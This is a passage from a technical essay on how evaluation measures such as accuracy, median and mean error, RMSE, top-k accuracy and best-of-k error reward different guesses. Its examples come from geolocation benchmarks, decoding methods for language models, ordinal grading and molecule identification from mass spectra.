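| StreetCLIP, not trained on this dataset | 14.8% | 38.4% | 2,273 | 2,854 km |
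| Regression, which outputs coordinates directly | 0.7% | 56.5% | 3,028 | 1,481 km |
| ISNs, which choose a cell on a map grid | 4.2% | 66.8% | 3,331 | 2,308 km |
| RFM, which generates coordinates on a sphere | 5.4% | 76.2% | 3,767 | 1,069 km |

Of the four models, StreetCLIP names the right city most often but does worst on every other measure. The ISNs name the right city six times as often as the regression model, but their mean error is more than 800 km larger. Because city accuracy also depends on where borders fall, this reversal alone doesn't show that the error curves cross. But the ISNs also have a better GeoScore than the regression model, and GeoScore, like mean error, depends only on distance. Since these two measures rank the models in opposite orders, the models' error curves must cross. GeoScore gives most of its weight to short distances, so the ISNs probably have more close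 guesses and also more very distant ones.

Vision-language models show the same split. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. In one setting the models saw four fixed views, and in another they could take up to eight actions to turn and move through the street before guessing.

| Measure | Fixed views, Gemini 3.0 Flash | Fixed views, GPT-5 Mini | Navigation, Gemini 3.0 Flash | Navigation, GPT-5 Mini |
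|---|---|---|---|---|
| City accuracy | 39.5% | 30.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| Country accuracy | 65.6% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 81.2% |
| Median error | 118.5 km | 232.5 km | 5.0 km | 182.3 km |
| Mean error | 1,447 km | 777 km | 1,099 km | 900 km |

In both settings, Gemini has the lower median error and GPT-5 Mini has the lower mean error, so their curves cross. With navigation, half of Gemini's guesses fall within about 5 km, but it gets the continent wrong 26% of the time, compared with 11% for GPT-5 Mini. A few guesses on the wrong continent are enough to raise the mean by hundreds of kilometres without changing the median. The difference in mean error is clearest with fixed views, where it is far larger than the variation between runs.

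This crossing does not appear in every test of the two models. *Not Where You Think* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash on finding where people's photographs were taken, and Gemini was ahead on every summary measure. It placed 25.7% of images within 1 km, against 17.0% for GPT-5-mini, and 58.5% against 48.4% within 25 km. Its median error was 9 km against 29 km, and its mean error was 521 km against 1,321 km. The means are far above the medians because both models made some very distant guesses, but Gemini's were not enough to raise its mean error above GPT-5-mini's.

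### How often city accuracy and distance agree

On IMAGEO-Bench, the measures mostly agree. Ten models make 45 pairs. City accuracy and median error rank 36 of these pairs the same way on the street scenes and 31 on the American points of interest, and they rank the rest in opposite ways. Mean error agrees with city accuracy slightly more often, in 38 pairs on the street scenes and 34 on the points of interest.

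Four of the nine reversals on street scenes involve Gemini 1.5 Pro. It named the right city in 38.1% of cases and the right country in 82.6%, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.1% and 92.4%. Yet the older model had the lower median error (3.5 km against 4.2 km) and the lower mean error (161 km against 216 km). The same reversal appears on the points of interest. Because the older model is ahead on both distance measures, the reversal isn't evidence that the two error curves cross. It may have occurred because the older model gave good coordinates but poor addresses, which each model produced separately.

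Missing answers could also explain it. If a model gives no usable answer for a hard photograph, the photograph may be scored as a wrong city but left out of the average distance. Li and colleagues define an identification rate, the share of images with a valid answer, but don't list it in their main results, so it's unclear how much missing answers affect this comparison.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal, but refusals make it harder to interpret. On images resembling social media posts, GPT-4.1 placed 61% within 1 km and o3 placed 37%. But averaged over four datasets, o3 named the right city more often, by 41.3% to 36.6%. GPT-4.1 always gave a usable answer, whereas o3 refused or left out the coordinates 33.1% of the time. Another model, Idefics,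 failed in these ways 75.5% of the time, yet its country accuracy is 70.1%. If every failure counted as a wrong country, its accuracy could be at most 24.5%. The city and country figures must therefore either leave out some failures or include answers that named a place without giving coordinates. So o3's lead on cities may come from how the benchmark handles missing answers rather than from the size of its errors.

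## Which single guess each measure rewards

A model may assign probability to several possible answers but have to give only one, and the best choice depends on the measure. Two models that assign the same probabilities can therefore get different scores if they choose their answers differently.

### One belief and three best guesses

Suppose a model has to predict how many minutes remain until a bus leaves, and the evidence leaves three possibilities: 0 minutes with probability 0.4, 8 minutes with probability 0.3 and 10 minutes with probability 0.3. Over many such items, each guess would score as follows:

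| Guess | Exact-match accuracy | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 5.4 | 7.01 |
| 5.4 | 0% | 4.32 | 4.48 |
| 8 | 30% | 3.8 | 5.18 |
| 10 | 30% | 4.6 | 6.42 |

Guessing 0 gives the most exact hits, and guessing 8 gives the smallest mean absolute error. Guessing 5.4 gives the smallest RMSE but is never exactly right. If model A always answers 0 and model B always answers 8, A has higher accuracy and B has lower mean absolute error, although neither has any information that the other lacks.

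The best guess is the mode, the median or the mean of the belief, depending on the measure. Let $Y$ be the unknown true value and $a$ the guess. The guess is exactly right with probability $P(Y = a)$, so accuracy is highest when $a$ is the most probable value, the **mode**.

For absolute error, imagine raising the guess by a small step $h$ that doesn't pass any other possible value. The guess moves $h$ further from every value at or below $a$ and $h$ closer to every value above it, so

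$$\text{change in expected error} = h \times \big(P(Y \le a) - P(Y > a)\big)$$

Raising the guess lowers the expected error as long as less than half of the probability is at or below the guess. The best guess is therefore the **median**, where the probability at or below the guess first reaches one half. Between 0 and 8 minutes, each extra minute lowers the expected error by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, from 5.4 at 0 to 3.8 at 8. Above 8, each extra minute adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

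For squared error, let $\mu$ be the **mean**, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Deviations from the mean average out to zero, so the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y - a)^2 = \mathbb{E}(Y - \mu)^2 + (\mu - a)^2$$

The first part, 20.04 in the example, is the same for every guess. The second part is zero only when $a = \mu = 5.4$.

If a belief is symmetric and has a single peak, its mode, median and mean coincide, so the same guess is best for all three measures, as Gneiting notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2010). The best guesses can differ when a belief is lopsided or has several peaks.

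On a map, the counterpart of the median is the point with the smallest expected distance to the true place, and it may be far from every likely place. This could explain why the regression model on OSV-5M had a much lower mean error than the ISNs, even though its guesses were rarely in the right city. Its guess could be a point between the likely places, while an ISN's guess had to be one cell of a map grid.

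Classes in a tree have no mean, but the same conflict occurs. In the small animal tree, suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for dog, 0.3 for house cat and 0.3 for jaguar. "Dog" is the most probable answer, but its expected distance is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 edges. "House cat" has a lower expected distance, 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 edges, because it is only two edges from jaguar.

Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that the most probable class is always the best answer only if all mistakes are equally bad. For example, if missing an illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, "ill" is the better answer once its probability passes 25%.

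### Fixing the target before the forecast

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* simulates three forecasters who predict a volatile asset's value on 100,000 successive days without knowing which measure will apply. One knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean for each day. Another always answers 5, and the third always answers 0.05. Relative error in the table is the size of the miss divided by the forecast.

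| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Informed, reports the best guess for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always gives the same forecast has an absolute error of 0.96, slightly lower than the informed forecaster's 0.97. Another who ignores the evidence beats the informed forecaster on relative error. The informed forecaster loses because they report the mean, which is not the best guess for either measure. The asset's value is usually small and occasionally very large, so each day's median is only 0.455 times the mean. The median gives the lowest expected absolute error, and when the informed forecaster reports it instead, their error falls to 0.86.

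Gneiting concludes that before anyone makes a forecast, evaluators must either announce the measure or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or the median. If they announce the measure, each forecaster can work out the best answer for it. If they name the quantity, they must score it with a measure that rewards that quantity. If they ask only for "a prediction" and choose a measure later, the score mixes a forecaster's skill with how well the forecaster guessed what the evaluator wanted.

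A loss **elicits** a quantity if reporting that quantity always gives a lower expected loss than reporting anything else. Squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median. Each belongs to a family of losses that elicit the same quantity, so evaluators can use several measures without conflict if all of them come from one family. When a benchmark scores a single set of answers with both accuracy and RMSE, accuracy rewards the mode and RMSE rewards the mean, so no answer can be best on both if the two differ.

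### The mode of a continuous quantity

When the possible answers form a list, such as classes or whole numbers, exact-match accuracy rewards guessing the mode, which is the most probable answer. For a continuous quantity, each single value has probability zero, so every guess has an expected accuracy of zero. The mode is then the value where the probability density is highest, and evaluators who want models to guess it need a different loss.

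Heinrich proved in 2014 that no loss elicits the mode of every continuous distribution. The proof relies on densities with a very tall, narrow spike that contains almost no probability. The mode lies in the spike, but even a large sample may include no values from it.

Such spikes are rare in practice, so Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, considered only continuous densities with a single peak. They proved that no loss elicits the mode for these either. Their argument starts with two almost flat distributions over the same interval, one with a slight peak at $x_1$ and the other with a slight peak at $x_2$. If a loss elicits the mode, $x_1$ must have the lower expected loss under the first distribution, and $x_2$ under the second. As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat one, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ must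 have the same expected loss under it. By applying this to every interval, they show that the loss can't depend on the guess, except for outcomes with zero total probability, and so can't reward guessing the peak.

Evaluators can elicit some other quantities indirectly. No loss elicits the variance, for example, but they can elicit the means of $Y$ and $Y^2$ and calculate the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, proved that this method fails for the mode. No finite set of quantities of the usual kind, which includes means and quantiles, is enough to calculate the mode for all smooth densities.

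### What a tolerance rewards instead

Accuracy within a tolerance $c$ rewards the midpoint of the interval of length $2c$ that contains the most probability. In the bus example, this midpoint moves back and forth as the tolerance grows. Below 1 minute, 0 is still a best guess and succeeds 40% of the time. At 1 minute, the best guess is 9, which is close enough to both 8 and 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. At 4 minutes, it is 4, which covers 0 and 8 and succeeds 70% of the time. At 5 minutes, it is 5, which always falls within the tolerance but, like 9 and 4, is never exactly right.

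The best guess approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks, but even a very small tolerance can be a poor substitute for a loss that elicits the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo tested this on a density with two peaks, a narrow, slightly taller one near −2 and a broad one at 2. In each trial they drew 10,000 values and found the interval containing the most values. With tolerances from 0.1 down to 0.001, the interval's midpoint was closer to the taller peak in only 424 to 447 of 1,000 trials.

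This happens because the expected counts are almost equal. At a tolerance of 0.1, the interval around the taller peak should contain about 408 of the 10,000 values and the one around the broad peak about 399, but each count varies by around 20 by chance. Telling the peaks apart at such a narrow tolerance therefore takes a great deal of data. With a tolerance of 0.5, the midpoint was never closer to the taller peak. Dearborn and Frongillo list the true midpoint at this tolerance as −1.98, but an interval that wide contains about 17.7% of the probability around the taller peak and 19.6% around the broad one, so a wide tolerance favours the broad peak even with unlimited data.

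### From numbers to text

Language models usually answer with the most probable output, or an approximation to it, whatever measure the evaluator uses. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this amounts to optimising for exact match. In its example, a model reads a product review and gives 1 star a probability of 0.3, 3 stars 0.3 and 5 stars 0.4. Guessing 5, the most probable rating, gives an expected error of 1.8 stars, while guessing 3, the median, gives 1.4.

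They tested the idea on 1,500 Amazon reviews with three sizes of PaLM-2, an older Google model. They replaced the model's most likely answer with the median of 16 sampled ratings, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model, but by only 0.003 for the largest. Larger models sometimes spread their probability over fewer ratings, and when all the probability is on one rating, the change makes no difference because the mode, median and mean are the same.

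Sentences have no median, but a similarity score can take the place of the distance. In **minimum Bayes risk decoding**, the model chooses the output with the highest expected similarity to the unknown right answer. If $P(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ and $u(h, y)$ is the similarity between a candidate $h$ and $y$, the choice is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} P(y)\, u(h, y)$$

If $u$ is 1 when two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, the sum is $P(h)$, and the rule selects the most probable output. Exact match is therefore a special case of the same rule, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues note in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025).

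A model can't list every possible text, so it generates a sample of outputs, compares each one with all the others and selects the one with the highest average similarity. Suppose two of five sampled translations are "The talks failed" and the other three are different wordings of "The talks were postponed", with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the repeated sentence. Counting each output's match with itself as 1, the repeated sentence scores (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.1)/5 = 0.46, and each of the other three scores (1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.56. The repeated sentence is the most frequent only because the probability of a postponement is divided among several wordings, and those wordings score higher because they are similar to each other.

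The most probable text can also be bad. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, recall that a wider search for high-probability translations can produce empty outputs, repeated phrases or copies of the input. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) also notes that a model's probabilities are an unreliable guide to what people prefer.

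### Experiments with different ways of choosing

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, tested answers chosen to minimize a particular distance. For questions with several right answers, such as which oceans border the USA, they sampled 20 responses and converted each into a set of answers. They measured distance by the number of items wrongly included or left out, a version of the Hamming loss. The set with the smallest average distance to the samples consists of the items that appear in at least half of them, and it may not match any single sample.

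With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the most frequent set had an average distance of 0.692 from the reference. The sampled set with the smallest expected distance averaged 0.674, and the newly built set averaged 0.601. The built set also beat the most frequent one on the other three models, by 6% to 15%. The gains were largest where a model's samples disagreed most. TriviaQA has one answer per question, and Tomov and colleagues used exact match for it. There, the distance-based choice was the same as the most frequent answer, as the theory predicts.

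Similarity scores can also conflict with each other. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, had language models mark the errors in translations and grade their severity. For each translation a model generated 256 candidate annotations, and different rules then selected one. The researchers checked how well the resulting scores ranked translations compared with human judgments. They also used two measures of overlap with the human annotation. F1 gives no credit for marking anything in a translation that the human annotator considered free of errors, while soft F1 gives partial credit if the marked errors are small. The results for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, were:

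| Rule for choosing | Ranking accuracy | Soft F1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.545 | 0.921 | 0.549 |
| Most frequent | 0.549 | 0.920 | 0.545 |
| Most similar in number and severity of errors | 0.563 | 0.875 | 0.222 |
| Most similar by soft F1 | 0.549 | 0.938 | 0.558 |
| Most similar by F1 | 0.536 | 0.918 | 0.577 |

Each similarity rule does best on the measure it targets. Matching the number and severity of errors gives the best ranking of translations but by far the worst F1, because an annotation can have the right number of errors in the wrong places. The same pattern held for two of the other three models. On the third, Llama-3.3-70B, choosing by soft F1 instead of probability raised soft F1 from 0.919 to 0.932 and lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.513.

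The conflict can be much larger in translation itself. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) compares ordinary outputs with translations chosen by combinations of automatic quality measures. One combination raised the score from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations, from 82.3 to 88.2. But BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 26.4 to 20.7. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the translations improved in ways that BLEU misses or only scored higher because of quirks in the neural measures.

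All of these rules also depend on the model's probabilities being right. Ichihara and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far the chosen output falls short of the best one. One part of the limit shrinks with more samples, and halving it takes about four times as many. Another part reflects the gap between the model's probabilities and those of human answers, and more samples don't reduce it.

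### Hedging towards the middle of a scale

When grades are ordered, a model can easily compromise on uncertain items by predicting a middle grade. Kandel (2026), in *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss*, calls this centre-class hedging and proposes a diagnostic for it, the Center-Hedging Rate, which is the share of items from the lowest and highest grades that the model assigns to the middle grade. When those two outer grades contain too few items, Kandel uses a wider version that covers the two lowest and two highest grades.

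The study tested small neural networks on one artificial dataset and three real ones, which covered red wines, white wines and abalones (sea snails whose shell rings indicate age). Kandel trained each network five times from different random starts. The proposed training penalty, AMOL, trains the network to spread its probability around the true grade and adds a weight to discourage hedging. On a scale from 0 to 6, the weight on the middle grade doubles when the true grade is 0 or 6 and stays normal when the true grade is 3. A one-sided version increases the weight only on the middle grade and those between it and the true grade.

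The main score in the study is **quadratic weighted kappa**, a common measure for ordered grades. It compares a model's mean squared error with the error that would result from pairing its answers with the true grades at random:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(\hat{y}_i - y_j)^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that gives every item the same grade scores 0, because random pairing doesn't change its error.

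Kappa rewards hedging less than RMSE does, even though both use squared distances. Suppose the true grades have a variance of 1, and a model's guesses are the best possible for RMSE and have a variance of 0.25. Ignoring rounding and the ends of the scale, the mean squared error is 0.75, and pairing guesses with true grades at random would give 1.25, so kappa is 1 − 0.75/1.25 = 0.4. If the model doubles each guess's distance from the average grade, its mean squared error rises to 1, but random pairing now gives 2, so kappa rises to 0.5. RMSE and kappa can therefore rank two models in opposite orders when one keeps its guesses closer to the average, even if both have the same information.

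The table shows kappa and the wider version of the hedging rate on the two datasets with the clearest results. OLL and SORD are earlier training methods that account for the distance between grades.

| Training method | White wine, kappa | White wine, hedging rate | Abalone, kappa | Abalone, hedging rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.530 | 33.4% | 0.693 | 10.0% |
| OLL | 0.568 | 24.9% | 0.731 | 10.8% |
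| SORD | 0.577 | 23.0% | 0.717 | 8.4% |
| AMOL | 0.594 | 13.7% | 0.735 | 5.5% |
| AMOL, one-sided | 0.599 | 9.0% | 0.726 | 0.1% |

The one-sided version has the lowest hedging rate on both datasets. On abalones, it never assigned an abalone from the lowest or highest grade to the middle one, while the cross-entropy network did so 7.4% of the time. But its overall agreement, measured by kappa, was slightly lower than that of ordinary AMOL (0.726 against 0.735). The hedging rate counts only answers in the exact middle, so a network can lower it by moving an item from the middle to another wrong grade, even one further from the truth. Kandel acknowledges that the one-sided version takes probability away from the middle without necessarily moving it to the correct extreme.

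Kandel's explanation of the hedging is less convincing than the measurements. The study attributes it to symmetric distance penalties, under which the middle grade supposedly has the lowest expected loss whatever the true grade is. But cross-entropy ignores distance, as Kandel also says, and it produced the most hedging on white wine. A simpler explanation is that most white wines in the data have middling grades. If a network can't tell an unusual wine from an ordinary one, a middle grade is the most probable answer, and exact-match accuracy rewards it too.

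Distance penalties also don't reward guessing the middle grade when the evidence points elsewhere. Suppose a model gives grade 0 a probability of 60% and divides the rest equally among grades 1 to 6. The best guess is 0 for absolute error and 1.4 for squared error, which is far from the middle grade of 3.

### Are hedged answers evasive?

Distance measures can still reward an answer to which the model assigns zero probability, such as 5.4 minutes for the bus. Tomov and colleagues describe a case where the measure rewards giving no answer. If a model's samples for the question about oceans are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", no ocean appears in half of them, so the empty set has the lowest expected distance under their measure. That distance is 1, while naming any one of the three oceans gives (0 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33. Tomov and colleagues see this as a useful way for a model to abstain, but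 it doesn't help a user who wanted the name of an ocean.

The usual defence of a compromise is that it is the right decision when larger mistakes do more harm. Suppose a bakery will sell 0, 8 or 10 cakes tomorrow, with the same probabilities as in the bus example, and loses one euro for every cake too many or too few. If it bakes 8, it loses 3.80 euros on average. Exact match favours baking none, because 0 is the most probable number, but that loses 5.40 euros on average.

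This defence works only if a compromise is of some use and the distance reflects the actual harm of each mistake. For example, a door code halfway between two likely codes won't open the door. In medicine, grading a severe case as moderate may do far more harm than the opposite mistake, so a symmetric distance would make the model too cautious about giving severe grades. A loss that penalizes missed severe cases more heavily would be a better remedy than exact match.

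The constant forecast of 0.05 beat the informed forecaster on absolute error only because the informed forecaster reported the mean, which doesn't match that measure. When the informed forecaster reported the median instead, it won easily, so the earlier loss isn't a fair criticism of hedging. A fairer one is that a single compromise guess hides the uncertainty behind it. A passenger who hears "5.4 minutes" can't tell that the bus may be leaving now. Gneiting argues that forecasts should ideally give probabilities for this reason, and a list of several guesses would also preserve some of the information.

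### Averages that are not valid answers

The average of two valid structures may not be a valid structure. Suppose an atom in a molecule can sit on either side of a flat ring, at the same distance from it. The average of the two positions is inside the ring, where the atom may not fit. Guessing that position still gives the lowest expected squared error if both sides are equally likely.

The same thing can happen when a model chooses each part of an answer separately. Suppose a question asks for the two winners of a shared prize, and a model gives equal probability to the pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each person appears in two of the three pairs, so {A, B, C} minimizes the expected Hamming distance. Its expected distance is 1, compared with 1.33 for any of the pairs, but it can't be an exact match because it names three winners instead of two.

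Choosing only among complete sampled outputs avoids impossible combinations if the samples are valid, but it may lose some of the improvement in distance. Tomov and colleagues ran into this limit in translation, where they represented each sampled translation as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and calculated the best average of these lists. With Gemma-3-12B, the average was closer to the reference than the most frequent translation was (a distance of 0.109 against 0.114). But the average was not a sentence, and COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, needs text, so they scored the sampled translation closest to the average. Its COMET score was 0.863, the same as the most frequent translation's.

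## Lists of guesses: top-k accuracy and best-of-k error

A model that may give several guesses has less need to compromise. In the bus example with three possible times, a list of 0, 8 and 10 minutes would always contain the right one. Top-k accuracy measures how often the list contains the right answer, and best-of-k error measures how far the closest guess is from that answer.

### What top-k accuracy adds and what it ignores

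Suppose model A's first guess is right on 50% of items, and the right answer is among its first five guesses on 55%. For model B, the figures are 40% and 80%. A is ahead at k = 1 and B at k = 5, because the second to fifth guesses add 5 percentage points for A and 40 for B. This can happen if A's later guesses are little better than random when its first is wrong, while B usually narrows the answer down to a few options but often ranks a wrong one first. A is the better choice for a program that acts on a single answer, and B is better for a person who can check five.

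Top-k accuracy ignores distance, while best-of-k error averages the distance to the closest guess:

$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{1 \le j \le k} d(\hat{y}_{i,j}, y_i)$$

Top-k accuracy and best-of-k error depend only on the closest guess in the list. If the true temperature is 20 degrees, the lists {20, 19, 21} and {20, −5, 40} both count as correct under top-3 accuracy and have a best-of-3 error of zero, although two of the guesses in the second list are far off.

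### The best list for each measure

Suppose the true value is 0, 1, 2 or 10, with probabilities 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.16, and a model may give two guesses. The last column of the table shows the average error for a user who picks one of the two guesses at random.

| Guesses | Top-2 accuracy | Best-of-2 error | Error of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 58% | 1.70 | 2.20 |
| 0 and 10 | 46% | 0.80 | 5.00 |
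| 1 and 10 | 44% | 0.56 | 4.80 |

The pair {0, 1} contains the right answer most often, but its best-of-2 error is three times that of {1, 10}, which leaves out 0, the most probable value. With {0, 1}, a true value of 10 is 9 away from the nearest guess, which alone adds 0.16 × 9 = 1.44 to the average error. Every possible value is within 1 of a guess in {1, 10}.

For top-k accuracy, the best list is the k most probable answers. For best-of-k error, each possible answer is compared only with its nearest guess, so the guesses divide the answers into k groups. If the distance is the absolute difference, the best guess for each group is its median, just as for a single guess. Here the groups are {0, 1, 2} and {10}, with medians 1 and 10.

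A single ranked list can be best for top-k accuracy at every k, since the three most probable answers include the two most probable. Often no single list is best for best-of-k error at every k. For example, if a value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best single guess is 1/2, but the best two guesses are 1/4 and 3/4.

The low best-of-2 error of {1, 10} is useful only to someone who can tell which guess is closer. A user who picks at random has an average error of 4.80 with this pair, more than twice the average with {0, 1}.

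### How extra guesses reduce the error

Best-of-k error falls as the list grows, even if the model knows nothing. Take a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Divide this range into k equal stretches and guess the middle of each one. The distance from the target to the nearest guess is then spread evenly between 0 and 1/(2k), so the average is

$$\text{best-of-}k\text{ error} = \frac{1}{4k}$$

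The error is 0.25 with one guess and 0.025 with ten. It also falls when the guesses are random. With k independent guesses from the same range, the expected error is (k + 3)/(2(k + 1)(k + 2)), which is 0.333 for one guess and 0.049 for ten.

A best-of-k error therefore needs a baseline with the same k. An error of 0.05 is good for a model with one guess, since the best guess without evidence has an error of 0.25. For a model with ten guesses, 0.05 is twice the error of evenly spaced guesses and about the same as the error of random guesses.

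Top-k accuracy also rises with k, but random guessing adds little to it when there are many possible answers. Five random guesses among 1,000 equally likely classes include the right one 0.5% of the time.

### Training for top-k accuracy

Top-k accuracy can't guide training directly, because a small change in a model's scores usually leaves the list unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Developers minimise a smoother loss instead. Yang and Koyejo (2020), in *On the Consistency of Top-k Surrogate Losses*, studied which losses lead to the right list. They call a loss top-k calibrated if, for every set of class probabilities, minimising its expected value puts the k most probable classes at the top.

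Cross-entropy is calibrated for every k, because it is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which rank all the classes correctly. Several earlier losses designed for top-k accuracy are not calibrated. These are hinge losses, which penalise a model unless the right class's score exceeds its rivals' scores by a margin. Yang and Koyejo give an example with k = 2 and 11 classes, two with a probability of 1/8 each and nine with 1/12 each. Two of these hinge losses are smallest when all 11 classes have the same score, so training need not put the two likelier classes on the list.

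Yang and Koyejo's replacement compares the score $s_y$ of the right class with $s_{[k+1]}$, the score in place k + 1:

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(1 + s_{[k+1]} - s_y,\ 0\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the right class scores at least 1 higher than the class ranked k + 1. This loss is calibrated, but it isn't convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

The good result for cross-entropy assumes a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. For linear models, which score each class by a weighted sum of the inputs, Yang and Koyejo proved that minimizing cross-entropy can fail to find a model with perfect top-2 accuracy even when one exists. Minimizing the loss they proposed does find such a model.

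None of this theory takes distance into account. In the example with values 0, 1, 2 and 10, a top-2 calibrated loss favours {0, 1}, the pair with the largest best-of-2 error in the table.

### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

Research on mass spectra tests these ideas unusually well because papers report both accuracy and two kinds of distance. In tandem mass spectrometry, an instrument charges molecules, breaks them up, and records the mass-to-charge ratio and abundance of the fragments. A model must then work out which atoms are bonded to which, often given the chemical formula as well. Different molecules can produce nearly the same spectrum. *FlowMS* (Nie and Gao, 2026) gives the example of leucine and isoleucine, which differ only in how a side chain branches.

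*MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) allows a list of guesses because a spectrum may not contain enough information to determine the structure. For both the first guess and the first ten, the benchmark reports top-k accuracy, the highest Tanimoto similarity of any guess to the true molecule, and the smallest graph distance. The graph distance counts the bonds in either molecule that have no counterpart in the other when the two are lined up as well as possible. If both molecules have 20 bonds and 18 match, the distance is 2 + 2 = 4.

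In a simpler version of the task, the model ranks up to 256 candidate molecules that it is given. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026), in *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, compared several ways of ranking candidates that share the true molecule's formula. One was to keep the default order of PubChem, a large public database of molecules, without using the spectrum. Another was to predict each candidate's spectrum with a model called GLACIER and rank the candidates by how well their predicted spectra matched the measured one.

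| Ranking | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Top-20 accuracy | Graph distance of first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.06% | 11.35% | 27.74% | 13.87 |
| PubChem's default order | 49.98% | 54.13% | 61.04% | 7.43 |
| GLACIER | 39.47% | 63.50% | 80.46% | 6.53 |

PubChem's order has higher top-1 accuracy than GLACIER, but GLACIER is well ahead at 5 and 20 guesses. PubChem's order ignores the spectrum, and Liu and colleagues suggest it does so well because chemists mostly have spectra for common, well-studied molecules. When the true molecule isn't the best-known candidate, the rest of PubChem's list helps much less than GLACIER's.

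PubChem's order also gets the first guess right more often than GLACIER, but its first guesses are further from the correct answer on average. Dividing average distance by error rate gives a mistake severity of about 14.9 for PubChem's order and 10.8 for GLACIER. Random guesses have a severity of 14.3, so when PubChem's order is wrong, its guess is about as far off as a random candidate.

### Training for hits or for similarity

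Methods that do use the spectrum can also differ because of what they were trained to do. Many first predict a molecular fingerprint, a string of bits that records which fragments a molecule contains, and then look for molecules that match it. De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues (2026), in *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry*, give a small example with four candidates:

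| Candidate fingerprint | Probability |
|---|---|
| 11000 | 0.05 |
| 10100 | 0.25 |
| 10010 | 0.30 |
| 11001 | 0.40 |

The best prediction for top-1 accuracy is 11001, the most probable candidate. But the fingerprint with the most bits right on average is 10000, because only the first bit is more likely to be 1 than 0. The best prediction for cosine similarity, another common measure of overlap, is 11111. Neither 10000 nor 11111 belongs to any candidate. Tanimoto similarity also favours 11001 here, so a similarity measure doesn't always conflict with accuracy.

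De Waele and colleagues also derived a limit on how much expected similarity a model can lose by choosing the most probable candidate. Let $p_1$ be that candidate's probability and $p_2$ the probability of the candidate with the highest expected similarity. If the similarity between any two different candidates is between $a$ and $b$, the loss is at most

$$(b - a)(1 - p_1 - p_2) - (1 - b)(p_1 - p_2)$$

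or zero if this is negative. The first term covers the cases where the truth is some third candidate, which may be closer to one choice than to the other by at most $b - a$. The second term is the least that the more probable candidate gains from being exactly right more often. With $p_1 = 0.4$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and similarities from 0.2 to 0.9, the limit is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.20.

The conflict also appeared in their experiments on MassSpecGym, where training losses with better fingerprint similarity tended to have lower top-1 accuracy.

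### Method pairs that the measures rank differently

When a model has to generate the molecule itself, exact hits are much rarer. The table shows results on MassSpecGym with the molecular formula known. The MS-GPT figures come from *MS-GPT* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Graph distance, first guess | Top-10 accuracy | Graph distance, best of 10 | Similarity, best of 10 |
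|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random molecules | 0% | 21.11 | 0% | 18.26 | 0.11 |
| MSNovelist | 0% | 39.84 | 0% | 18.83 | 0.15 |
| DiffMS | 2.30% | 13.96 | 4.25% | 11.68 | 0.39 |
| FOAM | 1.50% | 12.21 | 10.28% | 6.06 | 0.53 |
| FRIGID | 9.05% | 12.60 | 12.23% | 11.41 | 0.43 |
| MS-GPT | 10.22% | 12.09 | 13.21% | 10.55 | 0.45 |

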